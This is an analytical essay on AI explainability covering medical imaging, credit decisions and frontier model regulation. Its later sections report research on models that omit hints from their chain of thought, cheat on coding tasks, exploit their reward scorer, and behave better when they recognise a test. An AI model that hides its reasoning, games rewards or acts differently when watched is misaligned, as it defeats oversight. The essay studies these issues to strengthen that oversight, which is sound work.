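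Some image models are interpretable in a weaker sense. A prototype model learns typical image regions for each diagnosis and scores a new scan by its similarity to them. It can show that a region resembles a particular malignant example, and this explanation is partly faithful because the model uses that similarity to calculate the score. But a deep network computes the similarity, and it might match two lumps because the images have the same exposure, while the radiologist assumes it matched their ragged edges. The interpretability gap therefore remains, and developers would have to alter the exposure and the edges separately to find out which one the network used.

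Concept-based methods use terms that radiologists already know, such as spiculation, the spiky edge of some tumours. In TCAV, a prominent example, developers collect images with and without the concept and fit a linear classifier that separates them inside the network. The classifier gives a direction that represents "more spiculated". Developers then measure the share of cases in which moving in that direction raises the score for a diagnosis. A result of 0.8 for malignancy would mean that the score rose in 80% of cases, but it would not show whether it rose for a particular patient. If most of the spiculated examples came from one hospital, the direction might partly represent that hospital's scanner. TCAV is also a post-hoc method, so it needs testing as much as a heat map does.

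### Testing post-hoc explanations

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue for keeping post-hoc explanations as one tool among several. Their best evidence is an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw the AI's output with attribution maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the output alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Most experiments on doctors have found little or no benefit from maps, so this result suggests only that they help with some tasks.

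Hatherley and colleagues also accuse critics of a double standard, since human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached their judgments. Experts do this, but the mismatch matters more in some situations than in others. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when the real worry is how the change would affect the manager's own job. The budget may be a good justification, but finding the money won't change the answer. Likewise, paying off debt won't change a lender's decision if the denial letter cites debt but the decision depended on something else.

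If post-hoc explanations stay, someone has to test them. A framework published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026 sets three requirements for radiology:

- **Technical robustness.** The method should identify the right features and respond sensibly when the image or the model changes.
- **Fit to the user.** A general practitioner may need a different display from a specialist radiologist.
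- **Fit to the task.** A location helps a doctor plan a biopsy and a measurement helps with a widened aorta, but neither suits a model that estimates a child's bone age from the whole hand, where similar past cases would be more useful.

The framework divides the work among developers, vendors and hospitals. It rightly puts robustness first. In one experiment it draws on, attribution maps evidently made little difference to radiologists, who performed no worse with maps from a sham AI system that missed nearly every aneurysm than with maps from a good system.

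The second requirement could undermine the first. The framework suggests personalising explanations by training on human preferences, as developers do with chatbots. Doctors can judge whether an explanation is clear and plausible but not whether it is faithful, so this training would reward plausibility. The framework does call for new reliability checks as explanations change, and those checks would have to test faithfulness.

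*Evaluating Explainability* (2026), by scientists at the FDA's device centre, proposes a more detailed procedure. Developers first test whether similar images get similar explanations, then whether the explanations match experts' outlines, then whether they are faithful to the model. Only explanations that pass all three tests are then tested with doctors, which saves the doctors' time. The scientists tried the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. When they lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, the detection model's accuracy stayed stable but its heat maps changed noticeably.

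Testing plausibility before faithfulness could discard maps that expose a fault in the model. A map that correctly shows a network relying on a chest drain would fail the plausibility test before anyone checked whether it was faithful. *Evaluating Explainability* itself recommends judging plausibility and faithfulness independently. It would be safer to test faithfulness first and treat an implausible but faithful map as a warning about the model.

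Neither proposal settles who sets the threshold for passing. *Evaluating Explainability* states that it offers no threshold and that each application needs its own. It doesn't represent FDA policy, and the agency's draft advice to validate explanations gives no threshold either. For now, manufacturers therefore set their own, and they can pick a test that suits their method. Cinà and colleagues would let developers choose the technique but require them to justify it, so the choice would at least be documented.

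Hospitals can't fill the gap alone, because scrambling a network requires access to its weights, but they can test whether their doctors do better with the map than with the prediction alone. Regulators could also require a map to beat a trivial alternative as a minimum standard, without first agreeing on an ideal score. For localization, the alternative could be the fixed average patch that beat most attribution methods on pneumonia. For faithfulness, it could be removing parts of the image in random order. A map that fails should not be shown to doctors, although passing would not be enough to establish that a map is good.

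### Requiring counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation should help the affected person understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a better result. In their example of a counterfactual, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have brought approval. The bank doesn't have to reveal its code or weights, which avoids much of the conflict over trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues would go further than the GDPR by providing counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well as refusals, and for decisions in which a human took part.

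Ideally, the counterfactual changes as little as possible, but there is no single way to measure the size of a change. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts by at least £25,000. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £20,000 could qualify by earning £15,000 more or owing £15,000 less. To compare such changes, software can divide each by how much that feature typically varies between people.

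| Comparison group | Typical variation in income | Typical variation in debt | Size of the income change | Size of the debt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | £10,000 | £5,000 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Homeowners | £10,000 | £20,000 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The smallest change is to income on the first comparison and to debt on the second. Wachter and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend giving several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change.

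A lender can still be selective when it tells an applicant several changes that would reverse a refusal. If the applicant would also pass with a different postcode, the lender can truthfully mention income and debt and leave the postcode out. A regulator could require lenders to disclose every change that would reverse the decision. That is feasible for one feature at a time, but many refusals can be reversed only by changing two or more features, and a model with 300 features has 44,850 pairs.

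The advice may also fail because one change in a person's finances often brings others. Wachter and colleagues suggest describing linked changes together, such as those in income and career. Another problem is that the lender may replace the model before the applicant reapplies. A rule could require lenders to honour a counterfactual for, say, six months, so that the applicant could rely on it.

In medicine, a counterfactual is meant to show the doctor what the model responds to, not to give the patient something to act on. For example, software might alter a mammogram to show a smoother lump that the model would call low-risk. The doctor can learn what the model responds to only if the software changes one thing at a time. If it also makes the surrounding tissue less dense, the doctor can't tell which change mattered.

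### Which remedy serves which purpose

| Purpose | Proof of performance | Interpretable model | Tested attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Little help | Shows every factor and its weight | Shows the main factors | Shows what would have changed the result |
| Catching an error in one case | Shows only how often errors occur | Lets the reader check each step | Can help when the inputs have clear meanings | Can reveal a strange dependence |
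| Auditing for bias | Compares error rates between groups | Shows which traits the model uses | Can miss a trait the model uses | Tests whether changing a trait changes the result |
| Assigning responsibility | Shows whether the maker tested the product | Lets investigators retrace the decision | Suggests where to look | Shows whether a wrong input changed the result |

A person contesting a credit decision needs to know which facts the lender used and whether they are correct. An interpretable model helps most, followed by an accurate list of reasons, which can reveal a mistake in the file. Validation barely helps, because a lender can be right about 95% of applicants and still have refused this one by mistake.

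Attributions are more likely to help a doctor catch an error when each input means something by itself. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a risk score based on health records. If the attribution singles out the patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense, and may also notice that the model treated a worrying lab result as harmless. With an image, the doctor can't tell from the attribution whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place.

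A measure of uncertainty may be more useful for images, although it doesn't explain the prediction. One technique is to train several networks separately and compare their outputs. If five networks estimate the chance of pneumonia at 90%, 85%, 80%, 40% and 20%, the hospital can send the scan to a second reader. The comparison helps a doctor decide whether to trust the result, which is often what a doctor wants from a heat map. But networks trained on the same X-rays may all learn to rely on the chest drain, and would then all assign a high probability to the same wrong answer.

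An auditor looking for bias should begin by comparing error rates and approval rates across groups. Explanations can help to find the cause of a difference, but they can't replace this comparison. Changing only an applicant's recorded sex and rerunning the model shows whether it uses sex directly, but not whether it disadvantages women through part-time work or gaps in employment, because the test keeps those constant. Even a fully interpretable model can disadvantage a group indirectly, as with the reoffending models that use age and criminal history but not race. But people can see which factors an interpretable model uses and argue about whether to keep them. Babic and colleagues make an exception for such models when fairness is the main concern, as when software allocates a limited number of dialysis machines among patients, and would accept some loss of accuracy there.

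To assign responsibility, investigators need to reconstruct what happened. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* recommends that physicians be able to identify the factors crucial to an output, partly because possible liability affects how they behave. Babic and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations can show this, because these explanations only approximate the model. A product may also chain several black boxes together, so an investigator would have to combine partial explanations.

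A counterfactual is better suited to the legal question of whether a mistake caused the harm. If a clerk entered the wrong kidney function and the model recommended a dangerous dose, an investigator can correct the entry and rerun the same version of the model. If the recommendation doesn't change, the clerk's error didn't cause it.

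## Explanations of frontier AI models and the rules that might require them

A bank that refuses someone a loan must give them reasons, even if it used a large language model in the decision. The rules written specifically for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, require developers to disclose how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, but don't require them to explain individual outputs. Some proposals would make safety decisions rely more on explanations, and researchers have begun to measure how faithful those explanations are.

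### What the rules require now

| Rule | What developers must disclose | Reasons for individual outputs? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | A safety framework, and a report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards | No | Voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are in force |
| Senate Bill 53 (California) | A public safety framework, a report on each model, summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents | No | In force |
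| RAISE Act (New York) | Public safety protocols, serious incidents | No | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. These companies adopt a safety framework that includes a full assessment of systemic risks, as BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that justifies its risks as acceptable. The report explains the company's decision to release the model, but not the model's behaviour. The closest the Code comes to explaining a model's behaviour is in a list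 of example safeguards, which includes techniques for making a model's written reasoning transparent.

The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can demand access to a model, so it could test a developer's explanation itself, which someone refused a loan can't do.

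California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the new law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on each model's capabilities, risk assessments and outside evaluations. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called this a "very light-touch approach".

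The law does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, although it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that assured the public it would notice sabotage in a model's written reasoning would need some basis for the claim. Explanations could also matter after an incident, because developers must report some cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques against them. Someone has to decide whether the model deceived the company or made a mistake, and the output alone may not be enough to tell.

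New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act.

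In practice, these rules lead companies to publish documents about their procedures. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices align with California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU Code. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. It compares the Californian law with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment.

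### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that many of AI's risks come from nobody understanding how the models work. Developers can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would detect a tendency to lie or seek power, and bet that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability research to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

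Amodei nevertheless opposed making such scans compulsory, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He suggested that companies should instead disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. If scans had been compulsory without an agreed test, each developer could have chosen a method that made its model look good, which is also the weakness of the FDA's undefined "appropriate testing".

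The essay also said that opaque models cannot be used for mortgage decisions, because lenders must be able to explain those decisions. This is slightly too strong, since US law does not ban opaque credit models and lenders can apply attribution methods to them.

By autumn 2026 Amodei wanted much more regulation, but still did not propose compulsory explanations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace of progress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models for risks such as loss of control, and that the government could block a release or even a training run. It also reports that outside evaluators working within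 each company would get "roughly employee-like access". They could examine a model's reasoning or internal workings, but none of the five principles obliges the developer to show why a model did something.

OpenAI's main proposal is the safety case, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear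 power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them once staff or customers use them.

A safety case may depend on an explanation of the model, though it doesn't have to include one. A company that wants to let a model edit the code that trains its successor might argue that sabotage would take many steps of planning, that the model would have to write the plan down, and that a monitoring program would detect it. Evidence that the program reliably detects written plans supports only the last claim, and the argument fails if the model can plan without writing anything down.

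OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for safety standards shared by all developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal sets no passing level or method of measurement. A developer could pass such a check with an unfaithful explanation unless the standard defined both.

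### What a chain of thought leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. Unlike a heat map, this text is part of how the model reaches its output, because the model uses it as input when generating the rest. But the model also does a great deal of computation that does not appear in the text, so the chain of thought is a faithful explanation only if it mentions what the answer depended on.

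Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured the answer, an answer hidden in data attached to the question, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

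The hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used appeared in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

In a second experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six training environments it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. It often wrote a long justification for the wrong answer instead.

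How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If a model mentions a signal in a share $r$ of the cases in which it uses it, the chance that at least one of $n$ such cases reveals it is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

| Share of uses mentioned | 1 case | 10 cases | 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 95% |

A developer who reads many transcripts may therefore discover a model's bad habit even when it isn't visible in most of them, while someone checking one answer will probably miss it. Attribution maps were likewise more useful to developers looking for faults than to radiologists judging one scan. The calculation assumes that cases are independent, however. If a particular kind of signal never appears in a model's transcripts, reading more of them won't reveal it.

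The hints were also easy to use. A model could copy the answer without working anything out, so it had little need to write about the hint. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, made the hints so complicated that models had to calculate the answer, and the models almost always wrote out the calculation. Chains of thought are thus more informative about long plans than about simple influences. This is a problem for credit decisions, where a language model could mark an applicant down for their postcode without writing out any reasoning.

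Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a reason to expect this pattern. A model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. For longer tasks, it has to store intermediate results, and current designs store them mainly in the written text. They conclude that reading this text is a valuable way to oversee AI, but a fragile one, because developers could ruin it by rewarding reasoning that looks good or by switching to designs that reason without words. They recommend that developers measure how well outsiders can monitor a model from its chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it.

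The most useful measurements compare a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, or chain of thought, with one given only its actions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested this on a model that cheated on programming tasks. The monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of the cheating, and the one given only the actions caught 60%. Many studies of doctors and heat maps did not compare performance with and without the explanation in this way. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 24 environments. Reading the chain of thought usually worked better than watching actions alone, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. These results apply to the models tested, and later models may evade monitoring.

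### Tracing the calculation inside a model

In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing part of a model's calculation directly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal steps contributed to the model's next word.

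A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network to imitate the neurons using millions of internal features. (These are patterns inside the model, not features of its input.) Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. For one prompt, the researchers add correction terms so that the imitation gives exactly the original output. They also fix the model's attention pattern, which determines which earlier words it draws on. The total signal $h_t$ reaching an internal feature $t$ is then a simple sum:

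$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature or correction term, $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is an attribution. As with Integrated Gradients, the attributions add up to a total, but they also cover the steps between input and output. Finally, the researchers discard weak connections and group related features under readable labels.

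In Amodei's example, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and inserting those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. Deleting pixels from an X-ray usually shows only that the output changes, whereas this test confirmed a prediction of what the new output would be.

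In another example, the researchers gave the model the case of a pregnant woman with pain on the right side of her abdomen, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked it to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed that features representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, although neither the prompt nor the answer named the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a symptom that fitted a different diagnosis. A doctor would learn more from this graph than from a highlighted word, because the graph identifies the diagnosis the model was using.

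The graphs can also contradict a model's own account of its reasoning. When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one. In another case, Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't calculate, and the user suggested an answer. The graph showed that Claude worked backwards from that answer to invent an intermediate result. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, so they would have passed a plausibility test.

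Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even a successful graph leaves out much of the calculation. It takes the attention pattern as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. Some of the signal also passes through correction terms that nobody can interpret. Without those corrections, the best imitation network for a smaller research model chose the same next word as the original for only about half of the prompts.

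Searches for a model's internal features probably miss some of them. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in an earlier, medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model has none, just as an attribution of zero doesn't prove that a credit model ignores an input.

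Interventions can also give misleading results, because researchers sometimes have to push an internal feature well beyond its normal strength before the output changes, and the model may then behave in ways it never would otherwise. Tests that blacked out patches of a breast scan had the same problem. An intervention is more convincing when it is small, it produces a specific change that the researchers predicted, and changing a random feature by the same amount does nothing.

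### Which lessons from medicine and credit apply

A law that simply required developers to "explain" a model's behaviour would repeat the ambiguity that lets lenders choose between several lists of reasons. People can mean different things by "explain", and each meaning requires different evidence.

| Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Did this instruction or document change the answer? | Repeated runs with and without it |
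| Which internal steps produced this word? | An attribution graph checked by intervention |
| Did the model plan this in writing? | Its chain of thought, with a measured detection rate |
| Is the model safe enough for this use? | A safety case that combines capability tests, safeguards and monitoring |

No single explanation is enough to answer the last question. An attribution graph might correctly show why a model refused one request for help with a weapon but wouldn't show whether the model would refuse the same request in different words.

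The demand for evidence of faithfulness also applies to frontier models, and it is easier to meet there than in medicine. Researchers can plant a hint, insert a hidden goal or change an internal feature, then check whether the explanation reveals what they did. A developer should report the results separately for each kind of behaviour, because an average hides differences between them. R1 mentioned hints more often than Claude overall, but Claude mentioned the hint about unauthorised access more often. As with chest X-rays, a method that reveals planted faults may still miss one that nobody suspects.

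Tests on users need a different design here because the user is an expert investigator who may not know what is wrong with the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams who hadn't been told this to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

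The experiment is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't isolate the value of explanations, because the successful teams could also search the training data. A better test would give comparable teams the same model, data and time, but give only some of them the interpretability tool. It should also include models without a hidden objective, because otherwise a tool that made auditors suspect every model would appear to work.

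Like lenders, frontier developers control their own explanations. They choose which tests to run, which transcripts to publish and which attribution graphs to show. Amodei has conceded that in Anthropic's long risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators who would check training processes as well as finished models, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also recommends that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

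Evaluators may need more than access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could confirm or refute. Bank examiners have the same difficulty when they have no standard for judging whether a lender's stated reason for denying credit is accurate. For example, a developer could state in writing before an evaluation that its monitor catches 90% of a defined set of planted sabotage attempts. The evaluator could then build new attempts that the developer hasn't seen and measure the rate again.

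The last lesson, that explanations shouldn't replace evidence of performance, needs more adjustment. It applies fully where outsiders can test the result safely. If a company says its filters block requests for help with weapons, experts can try to get past them, and if they succeed, no explanation of the model's reasoning would outweigh that result. The lesson is harder to apply to catastrophes, because nobody can run a trial in which some models get the chance to cause one.

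### Where frontier models differ

A frontier model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards. An image classifier can also do well in validation and badly in a hospital, but not because it detected the test. Amodei compares relying on behaviour alone to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Explanations therefore matter more for judging frontier models than for judging chest X-ray software, provided the explanations pass tests of their own.

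Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in September 2025, shows how an explanation of a model's internal workings can be used to create a new performance test. In about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal features connected with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so the ordinary results had been somewhat too favourable. The experiment could not establish how the model would behave in every real situation, because suppressing some of these features may leave others in place.

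Frontier models also produce far more varied outputs than credit models. A credit model gives one score, so its developer can at least define what each feature contributed. A frontier model may write a thousand lines of code, search the web and send messages, but an attribution graph covers only one word at a time. An investigator has to decide which of thousands of steps to explain and may miss the one that mattered, which could be an omission, such as not opening a file.

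Time also limits how many graphs people can study. Anthropic's researchers estimated in 2025 that understanding the graph for a short prompt took a person a few hours. According to Stanton, the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve future models. At three hours a graph, one person working eight hours a day for all 14 days could study about 37 prompts. AI agents could now read many more graphs, but someone would have to check that their interpretations were faithful, since they might favour a tidy explanation, as people do.

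The biggest difference is in what the reader needs. European courts insist that an explanation of a credit score be short and intelligible because an ordinary person has to use it. An auditor of a frontier model can work with long technical documents, run the model again and keep trade secrets confidential, so neither complexity nor secrecy is a good reason to withhold information from the auditor. But while a refused borrower can use one accurate statement about one decision, the auditor has to judge how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Developers of frontier models can't yet give the kind of guarantee over a wider range of inputs that Günther and colleagues call for, so an auditor has to treat each explanation as a lead for further tests.
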